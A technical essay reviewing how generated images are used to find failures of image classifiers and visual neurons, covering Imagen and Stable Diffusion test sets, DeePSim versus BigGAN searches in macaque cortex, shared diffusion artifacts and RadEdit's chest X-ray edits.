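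The other 30 confusions never occurred on the photographs, with or without the context. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs. That is plausible for a banana floating in the air, which the classifier called a toucan in only 0.047% of Imagen's images, but much less plausible for a white envelope with a red dot, which it called a ping-pong ball in 75% of them. Eight of the 30 confusions had rates above 5% with Imagen, and at 5% the chance of seeing no errors in 100 photographs is only 0.6%. Either the photographs didn't match the captions, which is possible because a program downloaded them, or these failures depend on something in Imagen's pictures. Looking through the photographs could show which explanation is right.

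A separate study supports the snowplow finding. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, built Stable Diffusion prompts from lists of viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather and backgrounds. When they asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, VGG16 labelled 25% of the images "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B, a newer network, did so for 1%. They then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for the 16 photographs that best matched the prompt. VGG16 labelled eight of these "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B labelled six.

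Metzen and colleagues report no matching set of ordinary minivan photographs, so they did not measure the effect of the snow, the colour and the viewpoint. But two groups using different generators and vehicles found the same wrong label, and both also got it with photographs. I find this more persuasive than the fly or crayfish examples. Testing ConvNeXt-B only on Stable Diffusion's minivans would have been falsely reassuring, because the network showed almost no problem on them.

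As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the fly and crayfish checks on a larger scale, but work on automating the search has continued. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that can write its own prompts, generate the images and read the classifier's scores, for example to compare the same scene in different seasons. The agent makes hypotheses easier to produce, but each one still has to be tested on photographs.

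### When the picture shows something else

Text-to-image models sometimes draw the wrong thing. Wiles and colleagues generated ten images for each of 200 classes and found that 3.95% did not show the right class, including 1.45% that showed something from the wrong WordNet family. The second figure is twice the 0.72% rate at which the classifier labeled generated images of flies on flowers as bees. In principle, Imagen could have drawn a bee in every image the classifier labeled a bee, and the classifier would have been right.

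Other classifiers provide good evidence against this. On the same flower prompt, ViT-B/8, a more accurate network, made the bee error in 0.0027% of images. If 0.72% of the images had shown bees, it should have labeled most of those images as bees. Even if the strict definition of a failure excluded nine out of ten bee images from ViT-B/8's count, only about 0.027% of the images would show bees, which is less than 4% of the ResNet50's errors. Metzen and colleagues use the same argument for their minivans, where the two networks' rates were 25% and 1%.

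The argument doesn't cover the nine bees from DALL-E 2, because the 1.45% is Imagen's error rate and the ViT-B/8 was given Imagen's images. DALL-E 2 may well have drawn some bees when prompted for an insect on a flower. Someone who knows insects could settle this by checking the nine pictures.

A low overall rate of wrong pictures is less reassuring than it sounds, because such pictures collect among the failures. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images shows the wrong object, the classifier names that object correctly, and it errs on a share $r$ of the remaining images. The fraction of apparent failures that are really label errors is then

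$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,r}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1.45\%$ and $r = 1\%$, this is about 60%. The effect is visible in the results of Maryam and colleagues, who had people judge the images from their genetic search. Among the recognisable images from Stable Diffusion, people agreed with the intended label for 86% to 93% of the pizzas but only 49% to 56% of the teddy bears. Their search is more likely than random sampling to produce images that don't match the intended label, so these figures don't carry over to Imagen.

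The errors are also uneven across classes. Imagen systematically misdrew only the porcupine. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion generated people for the class "redbone", a breed of hound. An average over 200 classes is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for flies. The ResNet50's failure rate gives a better bound for plain flies, because a picture from the wrong family would nearly always count as a failure, and the ResNet50 failed on only 0.48% of them. It failed on 4.11% of flies with the flower, so the bound is much looser for the pictures that matter most.

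Photographs can have the same problem. Many of the flies that visit flowers are hoverflies, which look like bees. A classifier that calls hoverflies bees would make more errors on photographs of flies on flowers even if it ignored the flowers. The higher error rate would be real, but it would be wrong to attribute it to the flowers. More photographs from the same search would not show whether the flowers matter, but photographs of one kind of fly on and off flowers would.

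### Blue crayfish, easy pictures and empty plates

Imagen also gets frequencies wrong. Wiles and colleagues looked at 100 of its images of crayfish and found that nine showed blue ones, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 in nature. A failure that affected only blue crayfish would therefore appear about 900 times as often in Imagen's images as in nature.

Blue colouring alone can't explain the "chainlink fence" labels. Only 0.00047% of Imagen's plain crayfish received that label, so even if all of those crayfish were blue, the rate among blue crayfish would be about 0.005%. Blue colouring combined with a net is harder to rule out. If 9% of the crayfish in nets were still blue and only blue ones failed, a 19% failure rate among them would account for the whole 1.73%. Checking the crayfish's colour in the 20 failed images would test this.

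Coverage gaps are the opposite problem. Using Imagen's plain prompt, the program found the green background for Persian cats. A person who tried "it is walking in the snow" got the label "snow leopard" five times as often, at a rate of 0.016%.

Imagen's images are also much easier to classify than photographs. The ResNet50 failed on 0.48% of its plain flies, 0.93% of its crayfish and 0.11% of its Persian cats, compared with 8%, 18% and 16% of ImageNet's test photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generated images are more typical of their class. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap with Stable Diffusion, even with prompts for odd backgrounds, textures and materials. A version of CLIP got about 94% to 96% of those images right, compared with 75% of ImageNet's photographs. But in *What's in Common?* (2025), models that take images and text generally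 did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones, perhaps because the synthetic scenes included unusual backgrounds and objects of implausible sizes.

Easy images don't undermine the direction of the fly result, but they make the 497-fold rise useless as a forecast. The rise is so large mainly because the starting rate is so small. If 0.1% of plain fly photographs were labeled "bee" and a flower multiplied the odds by 497, about a third of the photographs with flowers would be labeled "bee", or ten in 30 instead of two.

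In *Dataset Interfaces* (2023), Vendrow, Jain and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and a classifier trained on ImageNet got only 2% of the images right. Stable Diffusion's plates were almost all empty, while ImageNet's usually have food on them, so the low accuracy doesn't by itself show that grass confuses the classifier.

To separate the two, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the generator from ImageNet's own photographs of plates. With that word in the prompt, moving the plates to the grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while emptying them lowered it to 6%. The researchers then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that the weakness seen in the generated images was real but was caused by the missing food rather than the grass specified in the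 prompt.

The inequality offers some protection against this mistake because Imagen generates the images on both sides. Stable Diffusion also drew empty plates when the prompt didn't mention grass, so comparing the two prompts would probably have shown that grass wasn't the cause. But the comparison doesn't remove the effect of a habit that appears only with the added words. If Imagen draws flies hairier or closer up when there is a flower, the difference in error rates includes the effect of those changes.

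Photographs from a search engine can have the same kind of bias as generated images. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, it also returned mostly empty plates. Success on Google Images can therefore support the claim that the classifier fails on photographs without settling whether the named feature causes the failure.

### Fooling another classifier is a different test

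Wiles and colleagues also collected 12,332 Imagen images that fooled one ResNet50 and tested them on a second, trained the same way but from a different random initialization. The second network failed on 78% of them. Several networks pretrained on a larger set of photographs before training on ImageNet failed on 39% to 53%.

As with the BigGAN patches that fooled several networks, both classifiers could be reacting to the same generator artifact. Write $e_k(c, g)$ for the error rate of classifier $k$ on images with content $c$, which a photograph could also have, and generator artifacts $g$. The test with a second classifier compares $e_1(c, g)$ with $e_2(c, g)$, while the test with photographs compares $e_1(c, g)$ with $e_1(c, 0)$. It is possible to have

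$$e_1(c,g) = e_2(c,g) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad e_1(c,0) = e_2(c,0) = 0,$$

in which case every failure transfers to the other classifier and none transfers to photographs.

If the prompt asks for a fly and the picture shows a bee, every good classifier will appear to fail. Keeping only the images that fool several classifiers therefore raises the proportion of failures that are label errors. Suppose that 1% of the images show the wrong object, that one classifier errs on 5% of the rest, and that four classifiers share a fifth of those errors. Label errors then make up about 17% of the single classifier's apparent failures, but about half of those common to all four.

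Zhang and colleagues selected their test images in this way, keeping those that fooled four known models, and had 679 workers help remove bad ones. The remaining images also fooled models not used in the selection. One CLIP model got only 22% right. But the same model got 11% right on photographs selected the same way from ImageNet. Failures on both photographs and generated images transfer between classifiers, so we can't use transfer to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

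Part of the difficulty may be specific to generated images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 further on ImageNet plus either more ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that the known models had classified correctly. Adding generated pictures instead of photographs gave 17 percentage points more accuracy on the hard generated images, but only 1.3 points more on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that people took against varied backgrounds. Artifacts could explain this difference, but so could the unusual scenes, which ObjectNet doesn't reproduce.

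Newer generators still leave artifacts that networks can detect. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used captions to recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats with several recent generators. A network learned to separate the real images from the synthetic ones with very high confidence. This proves that the artifacts exist, but it doesn't show that an ordinary classifier reacts to them. In the same work, among classifiers trained only on synthetic images, the error on synthetic test images was at least a rough guide to the error on real ones.

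Recreating photographs also suggests a better transfer check. Researchers can caption photographs of flies on and off flowers, have the generator draw a counterpart from each caption, and measure the flower's effect on the error rate separately for the photographs and the counterparts. If the effect appears only in the counterparts, the generator is responsible, provided that people have confirmed that each counterpart shows the same kind of fly in the same setting as its photograph.

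## The same target searched with two generators

Researchers can also test what a generator contributes with a generator ablation, which repeats a search for the same target with the generator removed or replaced. Casper and colleagues ran a partial one when they left BigGAN out of their patch search. The most direct comparison comes from neuroscience, where researchers use image generators to find pictures that make a neuron fire. This is a form of feature visualization, scored by a neuron's firing rate or the output of one unit in an artificial network. As with an attack, if the search ends with a picture of a bird, the bird may come from the neuron or from the generator.

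### One generator, many targets

Much of this work uses a generator called DeePSim, which *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) applied to this kind of search. Its code consists of the 4,096 activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, rather than random numbers. DeePSim is trained to reconstruct the photograph that produced those activations, match the photograph's features, and fool a discriminator. The images it can produce therefore depend on both ImageNet's photographs and CaffeNet's features.

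Nguyen and colleagues used this generator on a network trained on a different set of 2.5 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of places. They judged by eye that the generator worked well for these scenes. It worked less well for ImageNet networks whose design was less like CaffeNet's, so an unclear picture from one of those networks is poor evidence that the network learned unclear features.

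They also asked whether the pictures show what the target responds to or what the generator tends to draw. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The first was the network with swapped colour channels. For the second, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, and for the third, they blurred them. The same generator, DeePSim, produced cut-up objects for the shuffled classes and washed-out ones for the blurred classes, while the ordinary classes often gave whole, sharp objects. So DeePSim doesn't force every picture to be whole and sharp. But it could draw all three alterations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a target responds to something the generator can't draw.

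In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues traced an apparent weakness of the generator to the target's training photographs. For some classes, the search returned patches of fur or a bus half out of the frame. They took five such classes, moved the photographs that showed the whole object in a standard pose into new classes, and trained a network again. The search then returned a complete school bus for the new bus class. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed the whole bus in that pose, compared with 49% for the brambling, a songbird that the search had drawn whole from the start.

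### Comparing scores

Unlike those experiments, which change the target and keep the generator, *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) searches the same target with different generators. Its genetic algorithm needs only the target's score for each picture, so it also works on living neurons, but Xiao and Kreiman evaluated it on network units, including the CaffeNet output for "goldfish". The highest activation that any of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs produced in that unit was 40.55. A search through DeePSim reached 72.42 after 10,000 pictures.

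They then replaced the standard generator with others from the DeePSim family, which start from different layers of the same network, and with a version trained on photographs of places. Several of these generators did equally well on the units they tested. The places version scored about as well as the ImageNet version on an ImageNet network and a places network. High scores therefore don't depend on training the generator and the target on the same photographs.

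But two equally high scores can come from very different pictures. When Xiao and Kreiman repeated searches with one generator from ten random starting points, the final scores typically varied by less than 10%, yet the pictures differed. In the later layers, a picture made from a code halfway between those of two results drew a weaker response than either. A unit may therefore have several separate groups of pictures that activate it strongly, and two generators could find different groups, so the pictures need to be compared as well as the scores.

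### Two searches at one recording site

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from two macaques in three brain areas: V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex; V4, an intermediate stage; and PIT, a later stage involved in recognising objects. In each session, they chose one recording site, usually a small cluster of neurons, and ran two searches for pictures that would raise its firing rate, one through DeePSim and the other through BigGAN. They mixed the pictures from both searches so that any drift in the recording affected both. Both searches used the same algorithm, except for the step size, which they had tuned for each generator on network units. They ran 170 paired searches and kept 154, dropping those that were unstable or too short.

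DeePSim mostly draws textures without clear objects, while BigGAN draws realistic objects. On a standard measure of distance from ImageNet photographs, BigGAN scored about 10, DeePSim 197 and white noise 416. But BigGAN had the larger coverage gap when Wang and Ponce tested how well each generator could reproduce random photographs. DeePSim came much closer to the originals, and BigGAN tended to draw an object whatever the photograph showed.

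At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like animal on grass. The site fired about equally for both. Wang and Ponce point out that the curved edge in the DeePSim picture also appears in the bird's neck. With only the BigGAN result, a researcher would probably have concluded that the site responds to birds. The DeePSim result shows that no bird is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the site responds to the curve, since the two pictures may share other features.

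They counted a search as successful if the site fired significantly more in two consecutive blocks of pictures than in the first two blocks ($p < 0.01$):

| Area | Sessions | Successful with DeePSim | Successful with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

A researcher with only BigGAN might have concluded that no picture could drive these V1 sites much harder. The criterion puts BigGAN at a slight disadvantage, because its first pictures already drove all three areas more strongly than DeePSim's did, which left less room for improvement. That disadvantage can't explain the results in V1 and V4, where DeePSim's final pictures also produced more firing. In PIT, the final responses were nearly identical.

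A search can fail because of a coverage gap or because it stops too early. In later experiments with four monkeys, Wang and Ponce started from the final BigGAN picture and changed it step by step in 10 to 20 directions. If the firing rate keeps rising in some direction, BigGAN can still draw a better picture. Among the directions that changed the firing rate significantly, 12% showed a steady rise or fall after searches that had raised firing strongly, compared with 36% after weak searches. So at least some of the weak searches had stopped before reaching the best picture available. The same check would be easy to run after a failed attack on a classifier, because a program can test thousands of directions.

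### DeePSim's advantage on network units

Wang and Ponce also ran both searches on units in image-recognition networks. DeePSim produced higher activations at every layer they tested, including the last, whose units represent object classes. This held whether they used an evolutionary algorithm or followed gradients, though the gap was smaller in the deepest layers of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial noise.

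Wang and Ponce attribute the result to the known tendency of such networks to rely on texture. But DeePSim may simply be easier to steer. They consider this possibility for the brain and argue against it because it predicts a DeePSim advantage in every area, which PIT didn't show. That argument doesn't apply to the networks, where DeePSim had the advantage everywhere. DeePSim also builds its pictures from CaffeNet's features, which may suit it to other networks of the same general kind. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that their two generators differ in design, training objective and features. A generator as flexible as DeePSim that draws coherent objects would help separate these explanations.

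The networks' object-class units responded more strongly to pictures that the search through BigGAN did not find than to its results. An attack through BigGAN finds the best picture that BigGAN can generate, which may be far from the picture that changes the classifier's output most.

### Pairs from the same site and pairs from different sites

A person can find something in common between almost any two pictures, so the curve in the bird's neck needs a control. Wang and Ponce took the strongest DeePSim picture and the strongest BigGAN picture from each session and measured how similar their features were in a late layer of a ResNet50, which gave 154 pairs from the same site. They then paired each DeePSim picture with the BigGAN pictures from the other 153 sessions, for $154 \times 153 = 23{,}562$ pairs. If both generators tend to put something in the middle of the frame, for example, that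 raises the similarity of both kinds of pair, so only the difference between the two averages can reflect the target.

The average similarity was 0.414 for the same site (standard deviation 0.084) and 0.397 for different sites (0.078). The difference of 0.017 is statistically significant ($p = 0.009$) but amounts to only about 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that a random same-site pair is more similar than a random different-site pair is

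$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.414 - 0.397}{\sqrt{0.084^2 + 0.078^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.15) \approx 0.56,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 0.50. Most of the overall likeness between the two generators' pictures therefore has nothing to do with which site guided the search.

It would be wrong to divide 0.397 by 0.414 and conclude that exactly 96% of the likeness is general, because unrelated pictures needn't score zero on this scale. A better yardstick is the likeness between two searches of one site with the same generator. Let $D_{\text{within}}$ be the amount by which such repeats are more similar than searches of different sites with that generator, and let $D_{\text{across}}$ be the 0.017 measured across generators. Then

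$$R = \frac{D_{\text{across}}}{D_{\text{within}}}$$

is the share of the target's influence that survives a change of generator. If $D_{\text{within}}$ were 0.03, more than half would survive, and the small difference would be good news. If it were 0.3, nearly all of it would depend on the generator. Wang and Ponce used 34 of their electrode locations more than once, so their data might allow a rough estimate, although the neurons near an electrode can change between days.

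The 0.017 difference probably understates the effect of a successful search, because it covers all 154 sessions and both searches succeeded in only 87, even by a looser criterion ($p < 0.05$). When a search fails, its final picture has little to do with the site. If the other 67 sessions contributed nothing, the difference among the 87 would be about $0.017 \times 154/87 = 0.030$, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations.

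However, the control compares sites in different brain areas, such as V1 with PIT, while a same-site pair always comes from one area. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (Rose, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) found that DeePSim searches in early visual areas often end with colourless lines, while searches in inferotemporal cortex often end with shapes that resemble faces, bodies and fruit. If BigGAN's pictures differ between areas in a similar way, some of the 0.017 reflects differences between areas rather than between individual sites. Pairing different sites within the same area would remove that part.

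Wang and Ponce also tried to make the important features clearer by fitting a model to each site's responses and then optimising a new picture for the model. The similarity between the two generators' pictures rose considerably, to 0.539 for the same site and 0.521 for different sites, but the gap between same-site and different-site pairs barely changed, from 0.017 to 0.018. Almost all of the gain also appeared in pairs with different targets, so someone who saw only the same-site pairs might wrongly think that the agreement about the target had improved.

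### Searches with no neuron at all

Rose and colleagues used a different control to see what DeePSim produces when no neuron guides it. They shuffled the numbers in the final codes from their neuron-guided searches, and they ran searches towards random codes. They measured each picture's complexity as the share of its wave components needed to reconstruct it. The median was about 0.16 for the neuron-guided pictures, 0.20 for the searches towards random codes, 0.22 for the shuffled codes and 0.49 for ImageNet photographs.

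The neuron-guided pictures were simpler than the generator's unguided ones, so the neurons did have an effect. Rose and colleagues also compare the neuron-guided pictures with photographs, and take the gap of about 0.33 as a sign that neurons can encode only so much complexity. But DeePSim's unguided pictures already fall short of photographs by 0.26 to 0.29. Most of the gap therefore exists without any neuron, so it is weak evidence about neurons.

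Attacks on classifiers could use the same control alongside the search on a network with random weights.

### Agreement about local features

The overall similarity of two pictures includes backgrounds and other details that may not affect the neuron, so Wang and Ponce compared the local features that predicted each site's firing. They passed all the pictures from a search through AlexNet, another early ImageNet classifier, and divided the result into a 13 by 13 grid. At each position, they fitted a linear model to predict the firing rate from AlexNet's features there. Among the positions where the model worked best, they kept the largest connected region and averaged the weights across it. This gave one list of weights per search, and they correlated the lists from the two generators.

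The median correlation was 0.13 for searches at the same site and 0.004 for searches at different sites ($p = 6 \times 10^{-7}$). It compares which features predict firing, not whether they appear in the same place, although Wang and Ponce call it a correlation between masks. The difference between the medians is roughly half a standard deviation, if the 0.029 margin they give for the median is its standard error. This is stronger evidence than the overall similarity because it concerns what changed the response, which matters more than how the pictures look. However, it covers only 84 same-site pairs, and if those came mostly from successful sessions, that would explain some of the improvement over the overall similarity.

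The comparison is also flawed because the two models for each site share some pictures and responses. Wang and Ponce showed ten fixed reference pictures throughout each session and included them when fitting the models for both generators. This overlap could make the models' weights agree even if the synthetic pictures had nothing in common. Refitting the models without the reference pictures would show how much of the 0.13 correlation remains. Even if the overlap had no effect, 0.13 would be a weak correlation, and individual sites ranged from −0.18 to 0.60. The weights clearly agree at some sites, but one can't assume that they agree at any particular site.

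DeePSim's and BigGAN's final pictures evoked equal firing at PIT sites on average, but DeePSim's evoked more in the first 90 milliseconds and BigGAN's evoked more after 110 milliseconds. Across sessions, the more the two time courses differed, the less similar the pictures were ($r = -0.29$), while the difference in average firing barely predicted how similar they were. An ordinary image classifier has no time course, but its penultimate-layer activations would likewise show whether two pictures receive the same label through different features.

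### How much a second generator adds

Suppose a search through one generator suggests that a target responds to some feature. Let $h$ be the chance that a search through another generator also shows the feature if the target really uses it, and $q$ the chance that it shows the feature even if the target doesn't. Agreement between the generators then multiplies the odds in favour of the feature by

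$$\frac{h}{q}.$$

With $h = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, the odds rise fourfold. If both generators tend to draw the feature, $q$ may also be 0.8, in which case the agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Searching for many other targets helps to estimate $q$, because most of them presumably don't use the feature.

That estimate can be wrong when both generators entangle the same features, like the hair and jaw in the earlier two-feature example. Both searches will show short hair for a target that responds only to jaws, but not for most other targets. The same-target pairs will be more alike than the different-target pairs, but the conclusion that the target responds to hair will be false.

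DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, so they may well share such ties. They may also share coverage gaps, since neither trained on photographs of things that ImageNet lacks. The places version of DeePSim is a better choice in this respect because it learned from different photographs. Comparing its pictures with those of the ImageNet version, for the same units, would reveal more than the scores alone.

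### Artifacts shared by GANs

Retraining the same kind of GAN from a new random start changes its artifacts surprisingly little. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, trained many copies of StyleGAN2 on the same photographs of faces, then used images from 15 of the copies to train detectors to tell generated faces from real ones. These detectors recognised 99.3% of the images from copies not used in their training. Detectors trained on only one copy did less well, so each copy also has artifacts of its own. But under a common setting that gives up some variety for better-looking faces, detectors trained on one copy recognised images from the others nearly perfectly.

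Pathak and Dufour next trained new copies to fool a detector as well. The copies succeeded without scoring worse on a standard measure of image quality, but they acquired new artifacts, which were again largely the same in every copy. New detectors recognised 99.6% of the images from unseen copies in this second round but only 85.8% by the fifth, so the copies were perhaps starting to diverge. An attack that succeeds through two copies of one GAN may depend on artifacts common to both. Pathak and Dufour left the overlap in artifacts between different GAN designs for later work.

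### Artifacts shared by diffusion models

Diffusion models can resemble one another even more closely. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models of different designs on the same small photographs. When the models started from the same noise and used a sampler that adds no further randomness, they produced nearly identical pictures. Replacing one such model with another would barely count as an ablation, because a search from the same starting noise would pass through nearly the same pictures.

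GANs did not behave this way. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GANs fail to capture the distribution of the photographs, but that doesn't follow. Rotating all of a GAN's codes changes which picture each code produces without changing the overall collection of pictures. Two GANs can therefore give different pictures for the same code and still have all the same tendencies in what they produce.

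Widely used diffusion models share artifacts despite differences in their training data and designs. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, built a detector by adding a single linear layer to DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network. They trained that layer only on ImageNet photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested the detector on nine other diffusion generators. The chance that it scored a random generated image as more synthetic than a random photograph was at least 92% for every generator and close to 100% for most. Two of the generators were recent and had very different designs, including one that works directly on pixels.

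This weakens the case for counting Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion as independent sources in the fly and crayfish tests, since all three are diffusion models. Cozzolino and colleagues did not test Imagen or DALL-E 2, but the detector recognised images from the later DALL-E 3 almost perfectly.

To find out what the detector responds to, Cozzolino and colleagues made near-copies of 1,000 photographs. They converted each photograph partway to noise, then used Stable Diffusion to remove the noise. The copies showed the same scenes, but the detector's score soon rose high enough to classify them as synthetic. The researchers then combined the coarse patterns of each photograph with the fine patterns of its copy, and vice versa. The detector's output mostly followed the coarse patterns.

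The usual precautions against hidden motifs, such as blurring or printing a patch, are meant to remove fine detail, so coarse artifacts could survive them. The detector remained accurate after moderate blurring, resizing and compression. These results are for diffusion models, though, and coarse artifacts in BigGAN's patches would need a separate test.

The copies also varied less than the photographs. Their variation was concentrated in fewer directions in the compressed codes that Stable Diffusion works on. Cozzolino and colleagues found this loss of variation in both versions of Stable Diffusion they tried. That fits a shared coverage gap, but the measurement doesn't show which content is missing.

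Researchers disagree about where the shared artifacts come from. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) attributes the success of general-purpose detectors to traces from the VAE, the component that turns a compressed code into pixels in models such as Stable Diffusion. Cozzolino and colleagues passed photographs through the VAE alone, and the share their detector recognised as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%. The detector also detected images from the generator that works directly on pixels, which has no VAE. Different detectors may well rely on different traces.

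### Pairing a GAN with a diffusion model

GANs and diffusion models seem to share fewer artifacts than two generators from the same family do. According to *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026), detectors that rely on the low-level artifacts of GANs do much worse on images from diffusion models. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that earlier detectors often specialise in one family, with a gap of 17.5 percentage points between the two families for one method. Repeating a search with one generator of each kind is therefore a better test than repeating it within a family. It still doesn't protect against entangled features, because these can come from the training photographs whatever the generator's design.

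The DINOv3 result makes it less safe to assume that an ordinary classifier ignores artifacts that a detector can find. Cozzolino and colleagues trained only the final layer, so the features that separate photographs from diffusion images were already in a network that nobody had trained for detection. A classifier built on those features could be sensitive to the same differences, though it may still ignore them.

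Near-copies of photographs would also make a better transfer check than images recreated from captions, because they stay much closer to the original scene. If a classifier labels photographs of flies correctly but mislabels many of the near-copies as bees, the diffusion model's artifacts are probably the cause.

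## Image edits that change more than was asked

A counterfactual image is an edited version of a real image that should differ from it in exactly one respect, whereas a near-copy should show no change that a person would notice. If the edit changed nothing else, the classifier's response would show whether it relies on the edited feature, which a single attack image leaves open. But a generator usually makes the edit, and if it has learned to draw two features together, it may change both.

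Chest X-rays illustrate the problem because they often show the treatment as well as the disease. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung collapses. Doctors may insert a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and appears on an X-ray as two thin white lines. A network trained to detect pneumothorax can score well by detecting drains instead, but it will then tend to miss untreated patients. An image generator trained on similar X-rays can also learn to associate drains with pneumothorax.

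### Removing the disease and the drain together

In *RadEdit* (2023), Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues wanted X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax to test whether classifiers rely on drains. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and first tried two existing editing methods with it.

LANCE changes the text prompt and lets the diffusion model redraw the whole image. With the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal chest X-ray, it removed both the pneumothorax and the chest drain from one image. Other edits deleted the markers that show the patient's left or right side, lowered the contrast or changed the field of view. The researchers attribute the missing drains to correlations in the diffusion model's training X-rays.

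DiffEdit confines the edit to a mask, which it finds by comparing the diffusion model's predictions under the old and new prompts. But the learned correlations also affect where those predictions differ. The masks often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain. They scored 18.4 on the Dice scale, where 100 means perfect overlap with the hand-drawn mask. Tuning the method on each image using its hand-drawn mask raised the score only to 33.8.

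Suppose a classifier relies entirely on drains. If an edit meant to remove only the pneumothorax also removes the drain, the output changes from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax". That is the correct answer, so the classifier appears to rely on the lung. Conversely, if an edit meant to remove only the drain also removes the pneumothorax, a classifier that relies only on the lung will change its output and appear to rely on drains.

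A patient who never had a pneumothorax would probably have no drain either, so LANCE's picture, which removes the drain too, is a reasonable guess at how that patient's X-ray would have looked. But it is the wrong picture for testing the classifier, which requires removing the disease while keeping the drain. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) separates these two questions. One part of the framework models how concepts cause one another, and another turns a given set of concepts into an image. For the drain test, a researcher has to set the disease and the drain directly, and the generator has to be able to draw the combination.

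### Separate masks for editing and keeping

RadEdit, a method developed by Pérez-García and colleagues, takes two masks as input. The edit mask $m_{\text{edit}}$ covers the disease, and the keep mask $m_{\text{keep}}$ covers whatever must stay, such as the drain.

The method first makes a series of noisy versions of the original X-ray, $\hat{x}_t$, and works out what noise to add at each denoising step to get from one version to the next. Repeating these steps unchanged reproduces the original. To edit the X-ray, the method repeats them with a new prompt.

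At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_u$). RadEdit combines the estimates as

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_u + w\, m_{\text{edit}} \odot (\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching positions. With $w = 15$, this greatly exaggerates the effect of the prompt, but only inside the edit mask. The step produces a slightly cleaner image, $x_{t-1}$. Inside the keep mask, the program then cancels any difference from the unedited version:

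$$x_{t-1}^{\text{new}} = x_{t-1} + m_{\text{keep}} \odot (\hat{x}_{t-1} - x_{t-1}).$$

The keep mask takes precedence wherever the masks overlap, for example where a drain runs through the pneumothorax, because the restoration comes last. The prompt doesn't guide areas outside both masks, but they can still change, which helps the edit blend in. DiffEdit freezes everything outside its single mask, and in one example this left a dark gap between the new disease and the border of the heart.

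The protection is only approximate at the pixel level. The diffusion model works on a compressed 64 by 64 grid, where each cell represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A decoder then redraws the whole X-ray, including the drain.

### Classifiers that kept reporting the disease

In one stress test, Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays. They had trained a classifier on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so it could succeed by recognising the collection. In a second test, they removed the pneumothorax and kept the drain. Only 1% of the X-rays in the collection they used show a drain without a pneumothorax. For each disease, they also trained a classifier that should depend less on the shortcut.

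| Disease | Training of the classifier | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from different collections | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from one collection | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Drains almost always accompany the disease | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Different X-rays, with disease and drains outlined | 93.7% | 81.7% |

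The edited X-rays no longer show the disease, so the correct answer is always negative. Both classifiers with biased training still labeled most of them positive.

An edit that failed to remove the disease would produce the same result, but the second pneumothorax classifier helps to rule this out. Even if all of its errors, 18.3% of the edited X-rays, came from images that still showed a pneumothorax, the first classifier would have been right on at most $17.9/81.7 \approx 22\%$ of the remaining images. This assumes that the second classifier detects any pneumothorax that remains.

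For COVID-19, the 74.4% and 76.0% are not directly comparable, because the real test set contains both positive and negative X-rays while the edited set contains only negatives. A better baseline would be how often the second classifier labelled the same X-rays negative before the edit. If it already labelled half of them negative, the edits had much less effect than the 76.0% suggests.

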